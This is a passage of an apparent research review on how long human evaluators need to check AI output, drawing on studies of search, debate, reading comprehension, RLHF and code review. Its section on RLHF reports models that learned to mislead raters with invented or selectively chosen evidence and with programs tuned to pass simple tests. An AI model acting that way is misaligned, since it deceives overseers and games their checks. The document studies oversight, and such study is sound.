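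But in that example, the evaluator's average belief in the 25 wrong answers falls from 75% to 50%, because research shows that ten of them are wrong. An evaluator who judged the strength of the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. Participants became more confident in them, so they must have overestimated the strength of their evidence. This could be because they favoured evidence for the AI's answer, but they could also have used bad sources or misunderstood what they read.

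Weak sources can make people who search online more likely to believe false claims. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people in the United States to judge recent news articles and randomly encouraged some of them to search online first. In the first of five experiments, the encouragement made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true. In the last, where the researchers could check whether people had searched, the increase was 10.7 points. Searching often made people more likely to believe true articles too.

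The increase in belief in false articles occurred mainly among people whose search results included unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe a false article as people who hadn't searched. This comparison was not randomized, because the search results depended on what people typed. Of the searches for a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches.

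People's beliefs can affect their choice of search terms without their noticing. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and to write a search for it. People who leaned towards thinking it was healthy tended to write searches about its benefits, while those who leaned the other way tended to write searches about its risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had meant to confirm what they believed.

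These differences matter because search wording can affect opinions. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people phrases to search for, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and people's opinions afterwards differed depending on the phrase. The same thing happened when people read ChatGPT's replies to such phrases. This makes it hard to separate confirmation bias from the effect of weak sources. An evaluator who takes search terms from an AI system's answer may get one-sided results, weigh them fairly, and still end up more confident in an error.

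Searching online sometimes weakens false beliefs. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that online searches reduced false beliefs on average, even when researchers told people to look for support for their view. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and found them less credible after searching online. Many reliable sites had rebutted common claims about COVID-19, so a contradiction was easy to find, whereas nobody had published a rebuttal of GPT-4's answer to a reworded question about hearsay.

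Missing knowledge is a third explanation. One participant had trouble understanding a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Someone in this position could find the page that settles the question and not realize it, like the radiologists whose eyes rested on a nodule that they didn't report.

The results of the ten people who saw no AI answer suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The best of them missed only five of the 48 questions, so that person must have correctly answered at least seven of the twelve that GPT-4 got wrong. The second best must have correctly answered at least six. So a person with a search engine could find the right answer for many of the AI's errors, though these two may have known more law or medicine than most, or been unusually good at research.

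*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) removed both difficulties by asking people to check AI-generated answers about news articles written for the general public. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Some people checked them against the whole article, others against three passages that a search program picked out, and others against an AI-written explanation.

People given the passages were about as accurate as those given the whole article, and faster. People given the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. Better material therefore helped even when the subject was easy and nobody had to look for a source. Reading GPT-4's reasoning may also have led the freelancers to accept more answers and catch fewer errors, although they could look for other evidence.

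Knowledge may also affect how people act on a bias. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* found that, in one of the biased groups, people with low health literacy opened fewer pages that contradicted their belief than unbiased people did, while those with high health literacy opened more. An expert who suspects that an AI answer is right may know where to look for the exception that would make it wrong.

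Confirmation bias probably contributed to the freelancers' errors, since they described something very like it in their own explanations. But the experiment can't show how much it contributed, because the researchers reported changes in belief only for people who had seen the AI's answer before searching. Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or have a stronger method to help them.

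### A bonus and permission to take longer

The researchers ran the second experiment in two waves with different rules. In the first, people earned nothing extra for being right. If they reached a conclusion before their twenty minutes were up, they had to spend the remaining time checking specific claims in the AI's answer. In the second, they could earn $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, could stop early if they felt more research wouldn't help, and had explicit permission to go beyond twenty minutes.

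Few people took the extra time. Accuracy hardly changed, except perhaps among those with guidance.

| | Correct without guidance | Correct with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| First wave (67 people) | 74% | 72% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 74% | 75% |

In the first wave, people with guidance were significantly less accurate than people without it. That difference disappeared in the second wave. The bonus may have led people to ignore unhelpful suggestions, but with so few people the change could also be due to chance.

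The comparison is simpler for people without guidance. The bonus nearly doubled what they could earn on most questions, but their average accuracy was the same with or without it. The result resembles that of the Nairobi experiment, where a month's income made students work longer but improved their accuracy on only one of the tasks. The evidence here is weaker, because the researchers changed several rules at once and did not randomly assign people to waves.

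The second wave is evidence against another possible explanation for the rise in confidence, that the first wave's instructions alone caused it by sending people who had finished early back to the AI's claims. The second wave had no such instruction and paid participants to be right, but they still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

It is unclear why few people went beyond twenty minutes. They may have found out all they could, felt sure enough already, or decided that the chance of another $15 wasn't worth another half hour. Only the first explanation would mean that longer research is useless.

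### Longer conversations and lower accuracy

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions that tested factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

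In the original data, each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right. If people were right 80% of the time after a given number of messages, they would be right about 74% of the time after five more. A manager might conclude that reviewers should keep their conversations with AI systems short.

Difficulty is a better explanation. People chose how long to talk, and someone who already knew an answer had no reason to ask anything. Accuracy was highest in conversations with no messages, where the model could not have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That would be enough to make the two together more accurate than either alone, even if no participant could tell when the model was wrong.

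The same experiment included questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so they rarely knew an answer beforehand. On these questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. In the original data, the number of messages varied about as much on the story questions as on the factual ones, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why the pattern appeared only on the factual questions. This supports the idea that prior knowledge produced the pattern.

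Long conversations could still do some harm. A model that defends its mistake over several messages might persuade someone who doubted it at first. Researchers could test this by comparing short and long conversations among people who answered the same question and were equally confident beforehand, or, better, by assigning the number of messages at random.

Long conversations can also help the model. To settle the £6 bonus, GPT-3.5 imitated participants' questioning. The best result was 84.9%, compared with the usual 75%, and came from imitating a participant who had held particularly long conversations. Recchia and colleagues think the longer exchanges gave the model more steps in which to correct itself. But 84.9% was the best of 192 attempts, so luck may account for some of the improvement.

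### An experiment that would measure the effect of time

Neither experiment randomized how long people spent. In the first, people decided when to stop asking questions, and in the second, everyone had roughly twenty minutes. The change in belief from before the research to after it compares the same person on the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain it. But that change combines the effects of searching, thinking and stating a belief again. Nobody researched for five minutes or for an hour, so belief in the AI's errors might rise for ten minutes and then fall as people reach better sources, or it might keep rising.

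Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether more time makes checking better or worse when the evaluator starts with the wrong belief. A suitable experiment would randomly give each person two, five, twenty or sixty minutes for each question, and rotate the times so that every question appeared with all four. People would have to work until the time ran out and then state their belief. The researchers would plot accuracy and confidence against time, separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

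The experiment should also show the AI's answer to some people before they do their research, to others only afterwards, and to a third group not at all. This would let the researchers tell whether people drift towards a wrong answer because the AI gave it or because the available evidence is misleading. If the third group drifts towards the same error, the evidence is the cause.

Researching a question before seeing the AI's answer might also be a better way to check it. Suppose people are right 73% of the time on their own, like the ten who saw no AI answer, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with an AI that is right 75% of the time on about 38% of questions, and those questions would include 73% of its errors. When they agreed with the AI, the answer would be right 89% of the time. A second reviewer could concentrate on the disagreements. The benefit would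 be smaller if people and AI systems tend to find the same questions hard.

Such an experiment would need many more AI errors than the twelve in the second experiment. With so few errors, a handful of unusually misleading questions could determine the result, no matter how many people judged them. It would be better to keep errors rare and use several hundred different questions, with each person answering only some of them. Making half of the AI's answers wrong would also provide more errors, but participants would soon learn to distrust the AI, and the experiment would no longer resemble supervising a system that is usually right.

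## AI output judged with short and long time allowances

Experiments in which people judge AI output usually set a single time limit, so most of the evidence on the effect of time comes from comparing different studies. This is risky because the studies also differ in their participants, questions and pay. The easiest to compare are a group of studies that take their questions from the same source, all about stories too long to read in the time allowed.

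### Answering questions about an unread story

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote 6,737 multiple-choice questions for *QuALITY*, a test of how well AI systems understand long texts, mostly science fiction stories. One question is about a character's feelings toward the rest of the crew, and a reader can't answer it by searching for a name.

To find out which questions needed careful reading, the researchers gave people 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords after reading each question and its four possible answers. People were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Without a time limit, people from the same pool of 45 workers agreed with the accepted answer 91.2% of the time.

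Time may not explain the whole gap, because the unhurried workers also earned a larger bonus for each correct answer, and their own votes helped decide which answer counted as correct. A separate check avoided the second problem by having three new people answer each of 367 questions without a time limit. Their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on questions that most hurried workers had got wrong, which means few of those questions misled people who had read the text.

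The unhurried workers took about 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer twenty questions about it, which is only about two and a half to three minutes per question. The hurried workers got every question from a different text, so they could never use one reading to answer several questions. Similarly, a reviewer needs less reading time per claim to check twenty claims about one contract than to check one claim about each of twenty contracts.

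Hurried workers also became more accurate with practice, improving from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, although the time limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the workers learned better ways to search. The questions changed between rounds, but the question writers earned bonuses for harder questions, which should have lowered accuracy.

### Limits between one minute and five

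The closest thing to an experiment that varied only the time limit is a pilot by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Workers had 60, 90 or 120 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story. The researchers report that the limit made "virtually no difference" to accuracy, which rose slightly between 60 and 90 seconds and tended to fall slightly between 90 and 120.

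However, people often didn't use all the time they were allowed. In the main experiment, where everyone had up to 90 seconds, the median time for people who had only the story was 69 seconds. Raising the limit makes no difference to someone who would have stopped before reaching it. The pilot therefore tested the effect of allowing people more time, which may be smaller than the effect of them actually spending more time.

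*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave participants a limit of five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers set this limit to make participants too weak for the task, as human overseers may be when AI systems know more than they do. Working alone, participants answered 48.6% of the four-choice questions correctly, almost exactly the accuracy that workers in the QuALITY study achieved in 45 seconds.

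The figure comes from only four people, who earned no bonus for accuracy. The researchers excluded a fifth person who scored 89% within the same five minutes. They couldn't rule out cheating, but their other dealings with this person suggested that they read unusually fast. If so, five minutes was enough for the one participant who could get through the story in that time, but it barely helped the others.

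These results suggest that accuracy stays nearly flat for several minutes and rises only when people have time to read most of the story. A manager who assumed the standard exponential curve, which rises fastest at the start, might see little gain from extending a check from one minute to five and wrongly conclude that time doesn't matter, when thirty minutes would have made a large difference.

### Help that replaces reading time

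People given the same five minutes did much better when they could question an AI system that had the story. They were right 76.8% of the time, while the system alone scored 66.9% at best. Many asked the system for a quotation and then searched the story to confirm it, so the system seems to have saved them much of the reading.

Combining the four participants' answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 86.0%. Combining the answers they gave without the AI yielded only 50.0%. Adding reviewers apparently helped only when each had learned something relevant.

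In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, some workers saw short quotations picked by a writer who had read the whole story. The quotations raised accuracy by roughly five or six percentage points and cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54. Adding written arguments for both answers brought no further improvement.

The same group tested longer time limits and more argument in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges had up to five minutes and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.8% when they also read arguments for each side. They then judged the same question again, with counter-arguments or further quotations and up to five more minutes. Their accuracy was 74.8% and 72.2%, no better than the first time.

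Debate worked better in studies where the judges couldn't see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and the judge decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after an average of 2.7 rounds. When they instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they took an average of 4.0 rounds and were right 74% of the time. The longer sessions were less accurate, probably because nobody could expose a dishonest adviser.

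Judges stopped after one round in 25% of the debates they got wrong. Michael and colleagues conclude that judges often stop too early and suggest requiring another round. This is plausible, but the 25% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of correct judgments came after one round.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate between AIs, 78% with a single AI adviser and 60% with only the question. The researchers report over a thousand hours of work for 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. Some judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this extra effort did not change their accuracy.

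Scores from two-choice and four-choice questions need adjusting before anyone can compare them, because guessing is right 50% of the time on the first kind and 25% on the second. If people either know the answer or guess at random, then

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Study | Time per question | What people could consult | Correct | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, hurried | 45 seconds | Story | 48% of four-choice questions | 31% |
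| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Up to 90 seconds | Story | About 67% of two-choice questions | 34% |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Up to 90 seconds | Story and quotations | About 73% of two-choice questions | 46% |
| Bowman and colleagues | Up to 5 minutes | Story | 49% of four-choice questions | 31% |
| Bowman and colleagues | Up to 5 minutes | Story and AI system | 77% of four-choice questions | 69% |
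| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Up to 5 minutes | Story and quotations | 75% of two-choice questions | 58% |
| Michael and colleagues | 2.7 rounds | Debate between people | 84% of two-choice questions | 68% |
| Khan and colleagues | At least 9 minutes on average | Debate between AI systems | 88% of two-choice questions | 76% |
| Pang and colleagues, unhurried | Under 3 minutes, with reading shared over 20 questions | Story | 91% of four-choice questions | 88% |

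For the two-turn experiment, where judges could abstain, the share known is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

People who could consult only the story knew about a third of the answers whether they had 45 seconds, 90 seconds or five minutes. This fits the idea that accuracy stays flat over a long range of time limits, but the rows don't form a single curve, because they come from different people and the debate studies used harder questions than the others. Only the pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds comes close to varying time alone. The two rows from the QuALITY study are the next closest, since the same pool of people did both tasks, but the pay and layout differed.

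### Half an hour on a question beyond the evaluator

Unlike the people in the story studies, someone checking graduate-level science can't understand everything they need just by reading it. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to look up. Experts in the relevant field were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognized. Highly skilled people from other fields were right 34% of the time, after spending an average of over 30 minutes per question with free use of the web.

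By the formula above, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers after half an hour. The experts did far better because of what they had learned over years. The researchers didn't test shorter or longer times, so the non-experts' accuracy might have kept rising slowly. But since they knew so few answers after the first half hour, a second would probably not have brought them close to the experts.

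The questions were meant to be unanswerable by web search, so this is close to a worst case. A good researcher could often have answered the questions given to the freelancers who spent twenty minutes researching each AI answer.

When *GPQA* appeared, the best AI systems scored well below the experts. By late 2025, leading systems were scoring above 90% on its hardest subset. A non-expert's half-hour check of an answer now adds very little, because the system is nearly always right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the non-expert is right 34% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 67% of the questions. The AI would be wrong on only about 12% of those, compared with 10% of all questions, so disagreement would hardly be a warning.

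### Answers trained to win approval

How accurately a person judges AI output in ten minutes also depends on how the AI system was trained. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgments of a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on human ratings.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to two-choice questions from QuALITY. They had three minutes per question and could read the story and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

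The training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Time limit | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
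| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 3 minutes | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

In the first row, people ended up less accurate than a coin toss. On the story questions, they also became more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence.

Lower effort doesn't explain the decline. People used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Checking for about the same time revealed less because the trained models made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. An accuracy–time curve measured on one AI system may therefore overestimate evaluators' accuracy on its successor, even if they are equally skilled and careful.

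Wen and colleagues list the time limits, which they call "decent yet not redundant", among the study's limitations. They add that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous users who may spend only about a minute on a judgment. The study didn't vary the time limits, so it can't show how much of the damage longer checks would undo.

More time would probably help people judge answers to questions about the stories. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, which someone who had read the whole story would be more likely to notice. Unhurried readers in the QuALITY study rarely got such questions wrong, though they weren't reading arguments designed to persuade them.

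It is less clear that more time would help with the programs. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and they would probably have passed another simple test too. Training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because the researchers had noticed that evaluators relied on such tests. An evaluator would need to use the extra time differently, for instance by trying very large inputs. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on testing and less on checking the logic.

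Giving the people who provide training data more time to deliberate may not prevent the problem either. The ratings behind the first row of the table came from the debate research by Khan and colleagues. The judges were told to do their best without a time limit, but they couldn't read the story, so they had little means of telling a true argument from a persuasive one.

### Checking whole projects

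More recent studies, such as *JudgmentBench* and *Pander Score*, tend to cap or record evaluation time without varying it. The most detailed account of time limits is in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on freelance projects such as video production, architecture and game development.

Evaluators compared the AI's work with a professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They were asked to take at most 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average. When they compared the work of two AI agents, they had 30 minutes and took 17.4 on average. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, about 60 times as long as the average 11.4-minute check.

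Checks were quick partly because the failures were obvious. About 18% of the AI's submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Evaluators also had instructions to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Accepting a project takes longer than rejecting one, because an evaluator has to check all of the work before concluding that it has no serious flaws.

For this reason, better AI work should take longer to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rejecting a project takes 10 minutes and accepting one takes 40. If 2.5% of projects deserve acceptance, the average check takes under 11 minutes. If half do, it takes 25 minutes, or longer if the remaining flaws are harder to find. Mazeika and colleagues make the same prediction in general terms. The best agent in their 2025 tests completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. AI agents have improved a great deal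 since, so the original time limits may already be too short.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that 20 minutes was enough to tell good work from bad. Almost every project failed, which makes agreement likely even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects, without looking at them, would agree about 94% of the time.

The researchers' own audits are better evidence. They rechecked every project that evaluators had accepted. Two of them also re-evaluated a random sample of 50 and found no wrongly rejected work. By their calculation, though, a sample that small is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's success rate.

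Evaluators agreed much less when they compared two AI agents' work, although they spent longer on these comparisons. They chose the same one of three verdicts (first better, second better or equal) 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They preferred opposite agents' work only 5.9% of the time. This task differs from comparing AI work with professional work, but it gives some idea of how agreement might fall once those two are close in quality.

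Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement among evaluators to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer checks. Nobody has yet tested longer checks by randomly giving some evaluators 20 minutes and others an hour for the same projects. Such a test would need projects with deliberately planted flaws. Without them, researchers could measure only agreement, which might rise with time either because evaluators had all found the flaw or because the same polished but faulty work had impressed them all.

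## Reviewers who decide for themselves how much to check

Most people who check AI output stop when they feel they have checked enough, which depends on what they expect to find. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of AI users said they always verify its output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The share who always check is probably lower than 38%, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

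In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked twelve regular users about times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. They said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry, the task didn't interest them, or the AI had already done well several times. Much of this was deliberate, and it is roughly what rational metareasoning recommends, since checking is worth the time only if it might change what happens next.

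But people didn't always notice that they had stopped checking. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another realized it only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Twelve interviews can't show how common such lapses are, but a manager who asks reviewers how carefully they check will miss the lapses that the reviewers didn't notice themselves.

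### Checks that could not have found the fault

The same researchers then watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills use an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automated tests missed. People could move on once the tests passed and they were satisfied.

The reviewers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But they chose their own times, and some of the extra minutes must have gone on repairing faults they had already found, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have caught the rest.

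How people used the time seems to have mattered more. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but often their checks could not have exposed the fault. For example, one program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

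In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the fault, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Halfway through, people saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%, although they did extra checks about as often as before. Their checks were better aimed. More frequent checking is unlikely to explain the improvement, though practice may explain some of it.

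A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task where the tests had failed, but in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the low-prevalence effect, in which people who rarely find faults miss more of them.

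### Help and bonuses that slow raters down

If reviewers choose to check too little, an employer might give them better tools or pay them for accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested both methods on people who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The table covers the 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about.

| What raters had | Correct |
|---|---|
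| No help | 67.3% |
| No help, but a bonus for accuracy | 68.9% |
| The AI's search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% |
| AI arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% |

All the kinds of help slowed raters down, but only the quotations made them significantly more accurate than raters with no help. Search results alone slowed raters the most and barely improved their accuracy. Raters may have spent the extra minutes reading material that the quotations would have narrowed down.

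The AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right and misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others.

The bonus doubled a rater's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. It had no significant effect overall. Among raters without help, accuracy on the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people, was 67% with the bonus and 61% without it. That gain would be valuable because an automated check lets those errors through. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.049) and one of many comparisons, so it could easily be chance.

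Practice may have improved accuracy more than either did. When raters from the same pool judged the full set of sentences again in a later round, their unaided accuracy was 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer helped.

### How much checking is worth it

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should check if they know how often drafts are faulty. The calculation starts from a detection curve. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of having found it after t minutes is

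1 − exp(−t/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The invented reviewer who had a 20% chance of spotting an error each minute follows this curve, with κ at about 4.5 minutes.

Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, and L the number of minutes that somebody loses later if the reviewer misses a fault instead of fixing it. After t minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an unfound fault is q × exp(−t/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as that chance, multiplied by L/κ, is more than one. The reviewer should therefore stop after

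t = κ × ln(qL/κ) minutes,

and at that point the chance of an unfound fault is κ/L. Surprisingly, this doesn't depend on q. With κ at 5 minutes and L at 590, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are faulty and less than one minute if 1% are. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault. A better AI system saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it is so good that checking no longer pays at all.

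A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are faulty when the true figure is 10% will save about 12 minutes a draft but let ten times as many faults through. By Lijo's formula, the net loss is about 33 minutes a draft. The opposite mistake, believing 10% when the true figure is 1%, results in a net loss of only about seven minutes. So trusting the system too little is safer than trusting it too much.

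Lijo tested the prediction about trust using language models as reviewers instead of people. In each review, a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked a short financial brief containing nine figures. The model could look figures up in company filings one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes.

In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no errors through. When he told it that only 3% were faulty, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and let 9 of the 12 faulty drafts through. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors got through only because it looked up less.

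The reviewing model's decision to skip the check was sensible given the 3% error rate it had been told, but that rate was false. At 3%, skipping the check would lose an average of 18 minutes, while checking all nine figures would take 27. Adding a warning to treat the rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo also measured the detection curve by limiting the number of lookups. With zero, one, three and nine lookups, the reviewer caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors. The best-fitting exponential curve predicts 0%, 28%, 62% and 95%, so it fits only roughly, though slightly better than a straight line. Under the exponential formula, a search also never quite finishes, whereas nine lookups covered everything in the brief.

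The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, who don't work from prices in a prompt. But the people in the interviews also checked less once they trusted the AI, so telling reviewers that a system is nearly always right may make them check less too. An employer should have good evidence before telling them that. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, someone would have to check about 350 drafts and find no faults.

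An employer can also use bonuses to encourage reviewers to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes making an AI assistant give wrong answers on some items and paying reviewers a bonus for getting those items right. Reviewers then have a reason to check even when the assistant's own errors have become rare.

### When the queue grows faster than the reviewers

At the company that He and colleagues followed, the number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its own. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. The share of changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

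The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful review to give and approved the rest with little checking. But reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so comments are an imperfect measure of effort.

The share of changes that developers had to undo stayed flat, but the number rose. The researchers estimate that each developer was making 1.4 times as many reversals as before, and 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds.

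A revert rate also depends heavily on who or what wrote the code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared code changes in public projects from late 2024 to mid-2025. Developers later reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent, and 11.5% of those by people. A team that switched to a better agent could review less carefully and still see its revert rate fall.

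### More items or a longer look

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that oversight is largely a question of how much time and effort it takes. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is an AI system whose actions people could each understand eventually, but which takes too many for them to do so in the time available. People often imagine instead a system whose actions no human could ever understand. Whoever runs the system has to decide how much effort to spend checking each action, and that determines how subtle a fault they can catch.

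This can be true despite the evidence for ceilings on accuracy, such as the non-experts who got only a third of graduate-level science questions right after half an hour on each, because a larger budget can pay for an expert, whose ceiling is higher. The argument is weaker where no expert exists or where the AI knows more than every expert.

A single reviewer with limited time can check more items or spend longer on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has 600 minutes, 10% of items are faulty, and each item takes 2 minutes to open and understand before checking starts. If an item is faulty, the chance of finding the fault within t minutes of checking is 0.8(1 − exp(−t/10)), so the reviewer would miss at least a fifth of faults however long they looked.

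| Checking time per item | Items checked | Faults caught | Share of faults found in checked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 150 | 2.2 | 15% |
| 6 minutes | 75 | 2.7 | 36% |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 20 minutes | 27 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 40 minutes | 14 | 1.1 | 79% |

The reviewer catches the most faults overall by spending about six minutes on each item, even though they miss nearly two-thirds of the faults in the items they check. At twenty minutes per item, they miss far fewer faults in each one but check so few items that they catch fewer faults overall. The set-up time makes very short checks inefficient. If understanding each item took ten minutes, as it might with a long contract, the best checking time would rise to between eleven and twelve minutes.

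Catching the most faults is the right goal when people will use the unchecked items anyway. Suppose 100 items are going out today, checked or not, and ten of them are faulty. Six-minute checks leave about 7.3 faults in circulation, and twenty-minute checks leave about 8.1.

Longer checks are right when nobody can use an item until a reviewer has approved it and a fault would do serious harm. Increasing the time per check from six minutes to twenty reduces the share of approved items that are faulty from 6.6% to 3.3%, but the reviewer approves only about 25 items instead of 72. Even with unlimited time, about 2.2% of approved items would be faulty, so if one fault could be a disaster, this reviewer isn't enough on their own.

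For training data, how much effort to spend on each judgment depends on how much a model learns from it. Shlegeris points out that if more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best with far fewer and far more expensive judgments than they buy now. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that in some conditions a mixture of cheap and expensive labels worked much better than either kind alone.

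*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) describes a method that gives more human checks to harder and more important tasks, and learns which tasks are hard as the checks come in. In two comparisons, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one and up to 4.5% fewer in the other. The smaller figure suggests that the benefit can be slight.

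Long checks also cause delays. Shlegeris distinguishes having too few reviews from getting them too late, for example when an AI agent has to wait for someone to approve its next step. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size.

### A second reviewer or a longer look

An employer has 22 minutes of reviewer time for an item. Each reviewer needs two minutes to understand it, so one reviewer can check it for 20 minutes, or two can check it for nine minutes each. The table uses the same invented detection curve and assumes that either reviewer can reject the item.

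| Total time per item | One reviewer | Two who miss different faults | Two who share the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 36% | 27% | 26% |
| 22 minutes | 69% | 72% | 67% |
| 42 minutes | 79% | 90% | 78% |

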